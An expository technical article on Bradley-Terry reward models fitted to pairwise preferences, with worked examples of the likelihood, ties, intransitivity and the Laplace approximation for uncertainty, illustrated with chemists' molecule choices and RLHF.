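# Bradley-Terry reward models with Laplace uncertainty, and their use in guiding search

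## Why pairwise choices are collected, and what is done with them

A Bradley-Terry reward model is a statistical model of what people prefer. It uses records of which of two items someone chose to give every item a score, with higher scores for items people like better. The Laplace approximation, which replaces a complicated probability distribution with a simple one, adds an estimate of how far off each score might be. A computer can then search for new items with high scores.

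Suppose a drug company has a million candidate molecules and a chemist who can usually recognise a promising one but cannot write down the rule. The company could ask the chemist to score each molecule out of ten, or to look at two at a time and choose which to take further. Novartis used pairs, as *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (Choung, Vianello and colleagues, 2023) describes. Over several months, 35 of the company's chemists gave more than 5,000 answers to a deliberately vague question: in an early screening campaign, which of these two compounds would you follow up?

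### Why compare when one could mark?

People use rating scales differently, so one chemist may give a seven to a molecule that another would give a five. A chemist may also rate a molecule more generously after seeing three bad ones. This effect is called anchoring, and Choung and colleagues partly blame it for the low agreement in earlier studies, where chemists rated molecules one after another. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that even a carefully trained person's scale can shift from one day to another. Choosing between two molecules requires no scale, because a chemist who is feeling generous will be generous to both.

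Comparisons can also be more accurate. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 people in each. Some participants answered every question with a number, while others saw the same questions in pairs and said which had the larger answer. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. When people judged the areas of circles, 6% of direct comparisons were wrong, against 18% of those derived from numbers. For distances between cities, the error rates were 17% and 46%. Advertising taglines, the task closest to a matter of taste, had no correct answers, so the researchers measured how often people disagreed. The gap there was much smaller, at 29% against 31%. Comparing was faster in all seven tasks, though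 presumably this was partly because people gave one answer per pair instead of two.

The result is a little surprising, because anyone who has the marks can work out the comparisons, so marks should contain at least as much information. Shah and colleagues argue that people do not compare two things by marking each and subtracting, so the two methods produce different errors. Still, a comparison yields only one bit, while a mark between 0 and 100 can carry several. In their analysis, comparisons do better only when the errors in them are rare enough. Shah and colleagues advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing.

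*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test, in which 15 experts each rated and compared the same 50 Chinese paintings. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts had made far more comparisons than ratings, which alone would make the rankings more stable, but comparisons still gave higher agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgments.

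Pairwise comparisons cannot show how good an item is in absolute terms. Zhao and colleagues had to use the ratings again to place their rankings on a common scale from 1 to 5. The drug company has the same difficulty, because it can learn from pairwise choices which molecule to make first, but not whether any of them is worth making.

Comparing also takes effort, because the judge must keep two items in mind, which is hard when they are long texts or videos. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) note in *The Benefits of Diversity* that most published work favours comparisons, and they know of only one study that argues the opposite. They propose collecting both comparisons and ratings. They find that this helps when the order among the very best items matters most and an algorithm directs the comparisons towards those items. A search for the best molecule fits that description rather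 well, so the case for using comparisons alone is weaker than their popularity suggests.

### The loop in four steps

A pairwise label records which of two items a person preferred. These labels are noisy because the same chemist may choose differently when shown a pair again. Choung and colleagues measured this in two preliminary rounds by including 20 repeated pairs, reordered and with their positions on the screen changed. Individual chemists repeated their earlier choice 79% to 100% of the time. Their average Cohen's kappa was about 0.6, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement between different chemists, measured on a related scale, was only 0.4 in the first round and 0.32 in the second.

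This randomness in the answers themselves is called label noise, and it can be larger still when people judge text. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of language-model responses again after three days, and they preferred the same response as before in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 73.9% of the comparisons where they had first called one response much better, and in 58.6% of those where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but as one would expect, preferences changed more often when the first judgment was close.

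Some of the noise is disagreement between annotators. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that the usual model follows even if every annotator is perfectly consistent, provided that annotators have different biases and the researcher picks one at random. Novartis pooled the labels from its 35 chemists as if one person had made them all. A score fitted to such labels describes a sort of average chemist and may not match the preferences of any real one.

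The next step is to fit a score to each item. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each item x has a hidden score r(x) and that people tend to choose the item with the higher score. Specifically, if P(a) and P(b) are the chances of choosing a and b when the two are compared, the log-odds of choosing a, log(P(a)/P(b)), equal r(a) − r(b). The odds depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding five to every score would not change them.

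In its classical use, the model gives each competitor a separate score, which works when every competitor plays often. Sun and colleagues cite a public contest in which 130 chatbots took part in over 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 each. The Novartis pool, by contrast, held about 1.8 million molecules, and 5,000 pairs can include less than 1% of them. The score therefore has to be a function of an item's features, with adjustable parameters θ, so that it also covers molecules nobody has judged. Such a function, fitted to labels, is called a reward model. Choung and colleagues used a neural network that takes a description of the molecule's structure as input. They tested how well it predicted the chemists' choices on pairs kept out of the fitting, using a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result rose from 0.6 with 1,000 labels to above 0.74 with all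 5,000, and it had not yet levelled off.

**Estimating the uncertainty.** Five thousand noisy answers cannot determine every molecule's score exactly, so the third step estimates how uncertain the scores are. Suppose the score has a single parameter θ, the value the chemist sets on each extra ring in a molecule. Before any labels arrive, θ might be positive or negative, though a very large value in either direction seems unlikely. The prior is the probability distribution that expresses this initial belief. Each label then changes this distribution. If the chemist keeps choosing the molecule with more rings, negative values of θ become less probable. The posterior is the distribution after all the labels have been taken into account.

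The posterior over a neural network's parameters, which can number in the millions, has no simple formula. The Laplace approximation finds the posterior's highest point, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, and replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred there. A Gaussian is a bell curve, which in one dimension is determined by its centre and its standard deviation (sd), a measure of its width. With many parameters, the Gaussian is narrow in directions where the posterior falls steeply and wide where it is nearly flat. Uncertainty about the parameters makes the score of any molecule uncertain too.

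This is epistemic uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty about a score that more labels would reduce. More labels don't reduce label noise. Suppose a chemist is asked repeatedly about the same two molecules, gives independent answers, and picks the first one 60% of the time. After ten answers, six of them for the first molecule, the true rate could easily lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. After a thousand answers with the same split, it almost certainly lies between 0.55 and 0.65. The epistemic uncertainty has nearly gone, but the next answer is about as hard to predict as before. Anyone who confuses the two when guiding a search will keep asking about pairs between which the chemist has no clear preference.

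A computer can use the score to search through far more candidates than any chemist could, either by ranking an existing list or by steering a program that proposes new molecules. Choung and colleagues steered such a program, and most of the molecules looked sensible to them. But they found it useful to restrain or stop the search once scores approached the limits of those in their data. Past that point the program began to produce odd and even chemically invalid molecules. They attributed this to the program exploiting the score in regions where the network had no training examples. This is a small case of overoptimisation, which means selecting so hard on a fitted score that true quality falls while the score rises.

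An uncertainty estimate ought to help here. A molecule unlike anything the chemists have judged should have a large standard deviation. A search can mark it down for that, or it might favour the molecule because new labels for it would give the model more information. In the second case, the uncertainty determines which labels to collect next. After every 1,000 answers, Choung and colleagues chose new pairs whose predicted difference in score was most uncertain, with a rule to keep the pairs varied. They estimated this uncertainty without the Laplace approximation, by running the network 100 times, each time with a random fifth of its units switched off, and measuring how much the prediction varied. Their search for new molecules used only the score.

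### Where the method came from

The idea that a hidden quantity underlies choices is about a century old. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. One of its examples is a person comparing handwriting specimens. Each specimen produces a reaction in the observer, which Thurstone called the "discriminal process", and this reaction varies from one occasion to the next. The specimen whose reaction ranks higher on that occasion seems better. In the best-known version of the theory, the variation is Gaussian.

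The mathematician Ernst Zermelo derived a different formula while trying to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs meet more often than others. In a paper that appeared in 1929, he worked out the playing strengths that make the observed results most probable. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, calls the work "far ahead of its time", and the field then saw little activity for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently developed the same model in 1952. According to *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*, they advised readers to judge differences in strength on a logarithmic scale. A modern reward model computes the logarithm of the strength as r(x). In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed a general rule of choice, under which the chance of picking an option from any set is proportional to its value. With two options, Luce's rule is the Bradley-Terry model.

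The method for estimating uncertainty came from separate work on neural networks. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, used Laplace's method to put error bars on a network's parameters and outputs. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, combined this method with a model of pairwise choices. They gave the hidden preference function a Gaussian-process prior, a distribution over functions that can make similar items likely to have similar values, and then applied the Laplace approximation to the posterior. They assumed Gaussian noise, as Thurstone did, so their model is closely related to the Bradley-Terry model but not identical to it.

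Reward models became prominent through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train programs on tasks whose reward is hard to write down, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. They showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, fitted a neural network to the choices with the Bradley-Terry model, and used the network's output as the reward. The backflip took about an hour of human time. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when one clip is far better, while the plain Bradley-Terry model gives such mistakes a probability close to zero. Developers of language models adopted the approach for qualities such as helpfulness, which are hard to capture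 in a formula (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*).

### Two questions for the evidence

Christiano and colleagues also estimated uncertainty by training several networks on resampled labels and measuring how much their predictions differed. They asked human judges to compare the pairs on which the networks disagreed most, but on some tasks this made the results worse. It is unclear from these results alone why. Christiano and colleagues called their estimate crude, and a better one might have helped. Or asking about the most uncertain pairs may have been a poor strategy for those tasks, however good the estimate.

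The first question is whether the estimated uncertainty is accurate. The Laplace method approximates the posterior with a Gaussian, which is symmetric, but the posterior may be skewed. The posterior also depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption and on the features the model receives. The second question is whether using the uncertainty improves the search, either by finding items that people prefer to those found with the score alone or by finding equally good items with fewer labels.

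## How the Bradley-Terry likelihood turns choices into a score

Solving the Bradley-Terry equation, log(P(a)/P(b)) = r(a) − r(b), for the probability gives

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

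### Where the logistic curve comes from

In Thurstone's theory, a chemist's impression of a molecule is its score plus a random error, and the chemist picks the molecule with the stronger impression. Economists call this a random utility model. The shape of the curve depends on how the errors are distributed, and it is logistic if they are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, which has a lopsided bell shape with a longer tail on the right. The chance that a Gumbel error falls below t is exp(−e^(−t)).

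To derive the curve, write u for e^(r(a)) and v for e^(r(b)). The impression of b falls below t with probability exp(−v e^(−t)). The impression of a has density u e^(−t) exp(−u e^(−t)) at t. The chemist prefers a when a's impression is some value t and b's is lower, so we multiply the two expressions and integrate over every t:

P(a preferred to b) = ∫ u e^(−t) exp(−(u + v) e^(−t)) dt = u/(u + v).

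The integrand is u/(u + v) times another Gumbel density, which integrates to 1, so the integral equals u/(u + v). Dividing top and bottom by u gives 1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))), which is σ(r(a) − r(b)).

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) collect more than twenty justifications for the Bradley-Terry model in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. One of them, from 1967, explains why errors might follow a Gumbel distribution. It assumes that each impression combines many small stimuli. The errors are Gumbel in many common cases if the strongest stimulus determines the impression, and Gaussian if the average does. Nobody knows which is closer to what a chemist's brain does, so this argument is a fairly weak reason to prefer either distribution.

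Gaussian errors lead to Thurstone's version, also called the probit model. The difference between two Gaussian errors is itself Gaussian, so P(a preferred to b) = Φ((r(a) − r(b))/sd), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z and sd is the standard deviation of the difference. With a suitable sd, this curve stays within 0.01 of the logistic one, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted models are usually very similar. The curves do differ in the tails, where at a gap of 5 the weaker item wins 0.67% of the time under the logistic curve and about 0.17% under the matched Gaussian one. One careless click on an obvious pair therefore distorts a Gaussian fit more. The logistic version also has simpler derivatives.

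### The likelihood and its derivatives

Let the score be linear, r(x) = θ·φ(x). Here φ(x) is a list of numbers that describe the item, called its features, and θ is a list of weights. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up. For label i, let d_i be the winner's features minus the loser's. The model then gives that label the probability p_i = σ(θ·d_i). If the labels are independent, the probability of all of them together is the product of the p_i, which statisticians call the likelihood. It is easier to work with its negative logarithm,

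L(θ) = −Σ log σ(θ·d_i) = Σ log(1 + e^(−θ·d_i)),

which is smallest where the labels are most probable.

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from features, with feature differences as the inputs. There is no intercept because a constant would cancel when we subtract. Ordinary software can therefore fit the model, but some programs reject data in which every outcome is "yes", so it helps to put the winner first in only half the pairs. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, write the final layer of a neural reward model in the same form.

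The gradient, the list of first derivatives, is

∇L(θ) = −Σ (1 − p_i) d_i.

The factor 1 − p_i is the probability the model gave to the outcome that didn't happen. A label with p_i = 0.99 contributes 0.01 times its feature difference, while one with p_i = 0.1 contributes 0.9 times its feature difference. Labels to which the model gave a low probability therefore tend to move θ the most.

Differentiating again gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

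∇²L(θ) = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) d_i d_iᵀ.

The curvature of L in any direction v is Σ p_i(1 − p_i)(v·d_i)². Every term is a square times a positive number, so the curvature is never negative and L is convex. L therefore has no local minimum worse than its global minimum, and a program that keeps moving downhill will not get stuck in a poor solution. This guarantee does not extend to a neural network whose earlier layers are also trained. Each labeled pair contributes one term to the curvature. The factor p_i(1 − p_i) peaks at 0.25 when the pair is evenly matched, and the whole term is zero when the two items do not differ along v.

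### Three molecules and two match-ups

Suppose chemists compare molecules A and B ten times and choose A eight times. Each molecule has its own score, and g = r(A) − r(B). The negative log-likelihood is then L = −8 log σ(g) − 2 log σ(−g), and its slope with respect to g is 10σ(g) − 8. The slope is zero where σ(g) = 0.8, so the fitted gap is g = log(0.8/0.2) = log 4 ≈ 1.386.

The chemists also compare B with C ten times and choose B seven times, which gives a gap of log(7/3) = 0.847. Nobody has compared A with C, but the two gaps add up to 2.234. Since σ(2.234) = 0.90, the model predicts that a chemist would choose A over C nine times in ten.

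The same calculation works with odds, which multiply along a chain, so 4 to 1 times 7 to 3 is 28 to 3. Hamilton and colleagues picture this as a test of A against C by way of B. A wins if it beats B and B beats C, which has probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. C wins if it beats B and B beats A, which has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If we ignore the mixed results, A wins 0.56/0.62 of the time, which is 0.90 again.

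None of the twenty labels tests this prediction, which follows from the assumption that one number per molecule is enough. If chemists then compared A with C and chose A only six times in ten, the fit could only approximate the three observed gaps, because only two can vary independently.

When each item has its own score, the fitted scores make each item's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. For a given schedule of comparisons, the scores therefore depend only on the win totals, so a win over the best molecule counts the same as a win over the worst.

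### Ten wins out of ten

Now let A win all ten comparisons with B. The negative log-likelihood is 10 log(1 + e^(−g)), which is 1.27 at a gap of 2, 0.067 at a gap of 5 and 0.0005 at a gap of 10. It keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. The estimate diverges to infinity, and the model predicts that A will beat both B and C every time, which ten labels can't justify.

Ford proved in 1957 that the scores are finite exactly when, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). A single undefeated item violates this condition.

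With features, this problem arises whenever some θ scores the winner higher in every pair, because scaling up that θ always lowers L further. Statisticians call this separation, and it is common when there are many features. One reward model that Luo and colleagues studied has 2,048 features in its last layer. If there are at most 2,048 labels, and no pair's feature difference is a linear combination of the others, some θ will reproduce every label, including any that are wrong.

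With a Gaussian prior on the gap g, centred on zero, the computer minimises 10 log(1 + e^(−g)) + g²/(2 sd²), where sd is the prior's standard deviation. The second term grows as g moves away from zero, so the minimum is always at a finite g, which is the MAP estimate.

| Prior sd of the gap | MAP estimate of the gap | Predicted chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2.65 | 0.93 |
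| 10 | 5.25 | 0.995 |
| no prior | infinite | 1 |

All the finite rows use the same ten labels. When the data are separated, the prior largely determines the size of the gap, so its standard deviation should be chosen carefully. A rough alternative is to add half an imaginary win to each side, which gives log(10.5/0.5) = 3.04.

With many parameters, the same prior on each weight adds |θ|²/(2 sd²) to L(θ). The sum is the negative log posterior, up to a constant. Its Hessian at the minimum, H, equals ∇²L plus 1/sd² on the diagonal. The curvature is then positive in every direction, so there is exactly one MAP estimate.

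### What no number of labels can settle

Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so researchers fix the constant by convention, usually by making the scores average zero or by setting one item's score to zero. This choice doesn't harm a search because the same item still scores highest.

There can be more than one free constant, though. If chemists compare molecules only within two separate projects, and each molecule has its own score, each project has its own constant. Labels for language models often have this structure because people usually compare two answers to the same prompt. Any part of the score that depends only on the prompt then cancels. As with the drug company's molecules, we cannot tell from the scores whether even the best answer is good enough. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes learning a probability for each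 of several fixed ratings instead, which requires judges to go back to marking some answers as good, normal or bad.

The labels also don't determine the scale of the scores. If the random errors are s times as large, the probability becomes σ((r(a) − r(b))/s), so doubling both s and all the scores leaves it unchanged. The usual model sets s to 1, which makes the noise the unit of measurement. A gap of 1.386 therefore means that people choose A four times as often as B, not that A is 1.386 units better in any chemical sense. If a second chemist shares the first one's view of A and B but makes errors twice as large, that chemist will choose A 67% of the time, and the fitted gap will be 0.693. Scores from two groups of judges are therefore hard to compare, even if the groups have the same tastes.

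### One number per item, or a function of its features

The classical model is a special case of the linear one in which each item has its own feature, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for all others, so each weight in θ is one item's score. Sparse comparisons rule out the classical model here, as with the Novartis pool. Sun and colleagues note that estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Fang and colleagues count about 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 answers in HH-RLHF, a public set of judgments about helpful and harmless answers, so each answer appears about once. Without a prior, the classical model would push nearly every winner's score to plus infinity and nearly every loser's to minus infinity.

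The regression version avoids this by sharing weights between items. Suppose A has three rings, B has one and C has none, and the score is θ times the number of rings. The twenty labels from the example are now used to estimate only θ. Setting the gradient to zero gives 20σ(2θ) + 10σ(θ) = 23, so θ is about 0.73. A new molecule with two rings, which no chemist has seen, scores 1.46, and the model predicts that it would beat C 81% of the time.

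However, the features must capture what the chemists care about. A model that only counts rings gives two molecules with the same number of rings the same score, even if one is poisonous. A neural network can learn a richer function. Sun and colleagues prove that its score differences approach the true ones as the number of labels grows, if the true score is smooth enough and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

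### Preferences that go round in circles

The model implies strong stochastic transitivity, which requires more than a consistent order. If people choose a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, they must choose a over c at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Rock, paper, scissors violates this condition, so no set of scores can reproduce that game. The restriction is severe in principle, because a hundred items form 4,950 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, while the classical model has only 99 free parameters.

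People can violate it too. A chemist might prefer a to b because it is more potent, b to c because it is easier to make, and c to a because it is safer. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) cites documented cases from animal dominance, competitive games and human judgment, and adds a cyclic part to the model.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, measured how much this matters in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Xing divided the observed log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder, which came to 4.2% of the total. Sampling noise alone would produce a remainder of 2.5% on average, and one of at least 4.2% with probability 0.008. So no set of scores fits these votes exactly, but the best set lost just 0.0034 bits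 of information per vote, out of a possible one bit, and some of that loss was sampling noise.

That error is small, though each chatbot's record averages over many prompts, which may hide larger cycles among individual answers. There is also a practical reason to keep a score. A true cycle has no best item for a search to find, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that the methods that handle cycles give up on a score altogether, which leaves a search with nothing to maximise.

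### One score for many people

Pooling labels from people who disagree does not give their average score. Suppose half of the chemists put A ahead of B by 3 and the other half put A behind by 1, so the average gap is 1. The first half choose A 95% of the time and the second half 27%, so A wins 61% of the pooled comparisons and the fitted gap is only 0.45.

Luo and colleagues looked for preferences that a single score misses. They kept a neural network's features fixed, found the main directions in which winning answers differ from losing ones, and used each direction as a separate θ. On test pairs about humour, the ordinary single θ picked the preferred answer 69% of the time, and the best of 100 directions did so 96% of the time. For user-friendliness the figures were 51% and 80%. Choosing the best direction on the test pairs themselves inflates its accuracy, but with more than 80 pairs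 in each category, the best of 100 would reach only about 65% by chance. Averaged over all the categories in that test, the best direction was barely better than the single θ, at 73.5% against 71.4%. A single score apparently predicts choices reasonably well overall but does badly on some particular preferences.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pooled pairwise labels cannot in general identify the different groups, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Fang and colleagues cite a special case, with exactly two groups and comparisons between all pairs of at least five items, in which the groups' scores are almost always recoverable in principle. It is much simpler to record who gave each label and fit separate scores where there are enough labels. A company that wants one list of molecules must still decide how to weigh its chemists against each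 other, which cannot be determined by a statistical model.

### Pairs that are hard for different reasons

In the Bradley-Terry model, the noise in a choice depends only on the gap between the two scores, so an even split implies equal scores. Xing argues that an even split can also occur when people fail to notice a large difference. For example, two answers may read equally well although one contains a subtle but serious error. Xing models the log-odds of choosing a over b as η + β(r(a) − r(b)), where β measures how much attention the judges give to the difference that matters, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for familiar formats. If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, attention only rescales the scores. If β varies between pairs, the fit can rank items in the wrong order.

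Xing's example has three answers with true scores of 2, 1 and 0. In one version, people choose the best answer over the middle one 60% of the time. They also choose it over the worst only 60% of the time, because its advantage there is hard to see. They choose the middle answer over the worst 88% of the time. The majority picks the better answer in every pair, yet the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the middle answer first because it has the most total wins. In 100 comparisons of each pair, the middle answer wins 40 + 88 = 128 times and the best wins 60 + 60 = 120 times.

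More labels of the same kind will not correct this, and neither will a prior or a larger network. When η is zero, the choices depend only on the product of β and the gap, so a large gap with little attention produces the same choices as a small gap with full attention. Even when β is known, halving attention roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which of two similar items is better.

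The evidence that attention varies this much comes from a simpler task. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The slope linking the true gap to the log-odds ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 between people. Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap, so recording how long judges take would be a simple way to help distinguish near-ties from missed differences. But results from judging angles may not carry over to judging molecules, and the cycles in the Chatbot Arena votes could have arisen from averaging over prompts and voters. Variation in attention can corrupt a ranking in principle, but how often it does so in real reward models is unknown.

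### Repeated opinions and ties

Multiplying the probabilities of the labels assumes that the labels are independent, but often they aren't. A chemist who dislikes one chemical group will repeatedly reject molecules for the same reason, and the six pairs derived from one ranking of four answers are not six independent judgments. If each opinion were counted ten times, the scores fitted without a prior would stay the same, but the curvature of L would be ten times too large and the model would look far too certain.

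Choosing each new pair based on earlier answers makes the pairs dependent, but this is mostly harmless. If an algorithm chooses pairs using only the labels and features already in the data, its choices add no factor that depends on θ to the likelihood. Problems arise when people choose pairs using private knowledge, for instance by entering only molecules they already think are good.

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for the answer "about the same", so ties have to be handled separately. Suppose A wins six comparisons with B, loses two and ties two. Dropping the ties gives a score gap of log(6/2) = 1.10, while counting each tie as half a win for both sides gives log(7/3) = 0.85. Davidson's 1970 model treats a tie as a third outcome. The probabilities of a win for a, a win for b and a tie are in the ratio u : v : ν√(uv), where u and v are again e^(r(a)) and e^(r(b)), and ν sets how common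 ties are. Among the comparisons with a winner, this reduces exactly to Bradley-Terry. So if Davidson's model is right, dropping the ties does not bias the scores, but it discards evidence that the items are close. A later section gives a practical example of this loss from robot planning.

A tie may also mean that the feature being compared did not stand out. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) compares items one feature at a time and finds that most comparisons produce no winner, often for this reason, which is Xing's problem again. How ties are treated can change the conclusions. Ties made up 31% of the original Chatbot Arena votes, and Xing dropped them. Counting them as half wins weakened the evidence for cycles, raising its probability under pure noise from 0.008 to 0.06.

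### Is the right order enough?

The Bradley-Terry model makes many doubtful assumptions, and Sun and colleagues argue that a search does not need it. If the aim is to pick the best item, any score that ranks the items correctly is enough, even if the differences between scores predict the wrong probabilities. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict, from one item at a time, whether that item won its comparison, and using the classifier's log-odds as the score. Because the classifier does not take pairs as input, it can use any standard classification method, including decision trees.

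The tests of this idea covered more than 12,000 runs with six language models. A gold scorer, a separate reward model used in place of human judges, supplied labels with varying amounts of noise. Each fitted score was then used to pick the best of 500 answers, and the gold scorer rated the pick. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifiers did better when there were more errors. Human labels usually have an error rate above 10%. The Bradley-Terry model was apparently harder to fit well from noisy data, even though the simulated noise followed the logistic curve that the model assumes.

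The classifier has its own weakness, because an item's chance of winning depends on its opponents. If good items mostly meet other good items, their win rates will understate their quality. The order of the scores is also enough only if the search ignores uncertainty. Suppose a cautious search ranks candidates by their score minus their sd. It prefers a candidate with a score of 2 and an sd of 0.2 to one with a score of 3 and an sd of 1.5, by 1.8 to 1.5. Stretching the scores without changing their order could reverse that choice. A search that weighs scores against their uncertainty therefore needs meaningful gaps between scores, which the Bradley-Terry model provides by measuring every gap in log-odds.

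## The Laplace approximation for a linear score, worked by hand

A search that weighs scores against their uncertainty needs a measure of that uncertainty, which the MAP estimate does not provide. The Laplace approximation estimates it from how sharply the posterior curves at its peak. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to the 18th century and calls it arguably the simplest way to approximate the posterior of a neural network. For a linear score, the calculation fits on a page.

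### From labels to a Gaussian

Give each weight the same Gaussian prior as before, centred on zero, and let λ be its precision, which is one divided by the variance. The negative log posterior is then

E(θ) = Σ log(1 + e^(−θ·d_i)) + (λ/2)|θ|² + constant.

The constant makes the posterior integrate to 1. It has no simple formula, so we have to approximate the posterior, but the constant does not affect where E is smallest. Machine-learning engineers call the λ term weight decay and often add it to stop weights from growing too large. Daxberger and colleagues point out that anyone who trains a model this way has already found a MAP estimate.

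Call the minimum θ̂. The slope of E is zero there, so Σ(1 − p_i)d_i = λθ̂, and a computer can solve this equation quickly because E is convex. Close to θ̂, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

E(θ) ≈ E(θ̂) + ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂), where H = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) d_i d_iᵀ + λI.

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and each p_i is evaluated at θ̂. There is no first-order term because the slope of E is zero at θ̂. Dropping the third-order and higher terms is the only approximation in the derivation. Since the posterior is proportional to e^(−E), it is approximately proportional to exp(−½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂)), which is a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance matrix H⁻¹. The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix are the variances of the weights, and the off-diagonal entries measure how the errors in two weights vary together. With a single weight, the variance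 is 1/H.

The approximation should improve as labels accumulate because, under fairly weak conditions, the posterior approaches a Gaussian as the number of observations grows. This result is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem (Antorán Cabiscol, 2024, *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*). With few labels, the posterior can be noticeably skewed.

### Ten labels and one weight

Suppose the score is w times the number of rings in a molecule. Chemists make ten comparisons between molecules that differ by one ring, and they choose the molecule with more rings eight times. Take d as the features of the molecule with more rings minus those of the other, so that d = 1 in every pair. With a standard normal prior on w, which has mean 0 and variance 1, λ is 1 and

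E(w) = 8 log(1 + e^(−w)) + 2 log(1 + e^w) + w²/2 + constant.

The slope is 10σ(w) − 8 + w, and the curvature is 10σ(w)(1 − σ(w)) + 1. Newton's method finds the minimum by repeatedly subtracting the slope divided by the curvature from w. At w = 0 the slope is −3 and the curvature is 3.5, so the first step gives w = 0.857. The second step gives 0.897, and further steps leave the third decimal place unchanged.

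At the MAP estimate of 0.897, σ(w) is 0.710. Therefore H = 10 × 0.710 × 0.290 + 1 = 3.06, and the standard deviation is 1/√3.06 = 0.57. The 95% range is −0.22 to 2.02. Under the Gaussian approximation, the probability that chemists like extra rings is 94%, so some doubt remains after ten labels.

Without a prior, the estimate would be log 4 = 1.386. The prior has a large effect here because it adds 1 to H, about as much as five more labels would, while the ten labels together add 2.06. If chemists instead made 100 comparisons and chose the extra ring 80 times, the MAP estimate would be 1.31, the sd would be 0.24, and the prior would supply only 6% of the precision.

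One way to choose λ is to pick the value that gives the observed labels the highest probability, averaged over the prior on w. The Laplace approximation also estimates this average, as the height of the peak times its width. For one weight, the height is the likelihood times the prior density at the MAP estimate, and the width is √(2π/H). MacKay, in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, reports that this criterion successfully chose the strength of weight decay. For the ten labels, the criterion gives the following results:

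| Prior sd of w | MAP estimate | sd after ten labels | Probability of the labels, relative to a prior sd of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 0.79 | 0.25 |

The labels are some evidence against a prior sd of 10, which puts most of its probability on weights far too large to fit two losses in ten. They provide little evidence for choosing between 0.5, 1 and 2, although the MAP estimate more than doubles over that range. With so few labels, the choice remains largely a matter of judgement.

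### Why close contests are informative

Each label adds p(1 − p)d² to the precision of a single weight. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even match, 0.20 at a gap of 1, 0.045 at a gap of 3 and 0.0066 at a gap of 5. About 38 labels at a gap of 5 add as much precision as one label from an even match with the same d.

The factor p(1 − p) comes from comparing the change in the win rate with the noise in a single outcome. If the true gap changes by a small amount δ, the chance of a win changes by about p(1 − p)δ. The variance of a single outcome is also p(1 − p), so the squared change divided by the variance is about p(1 − p)δ². Raising the gap from 0 to 1 moves the win rate from 50% to 73%, which would take a few dozen labels to detect. Raising it from 5 to 6 moves the win rate from 99.3% to 99.8%, which would take thousands.

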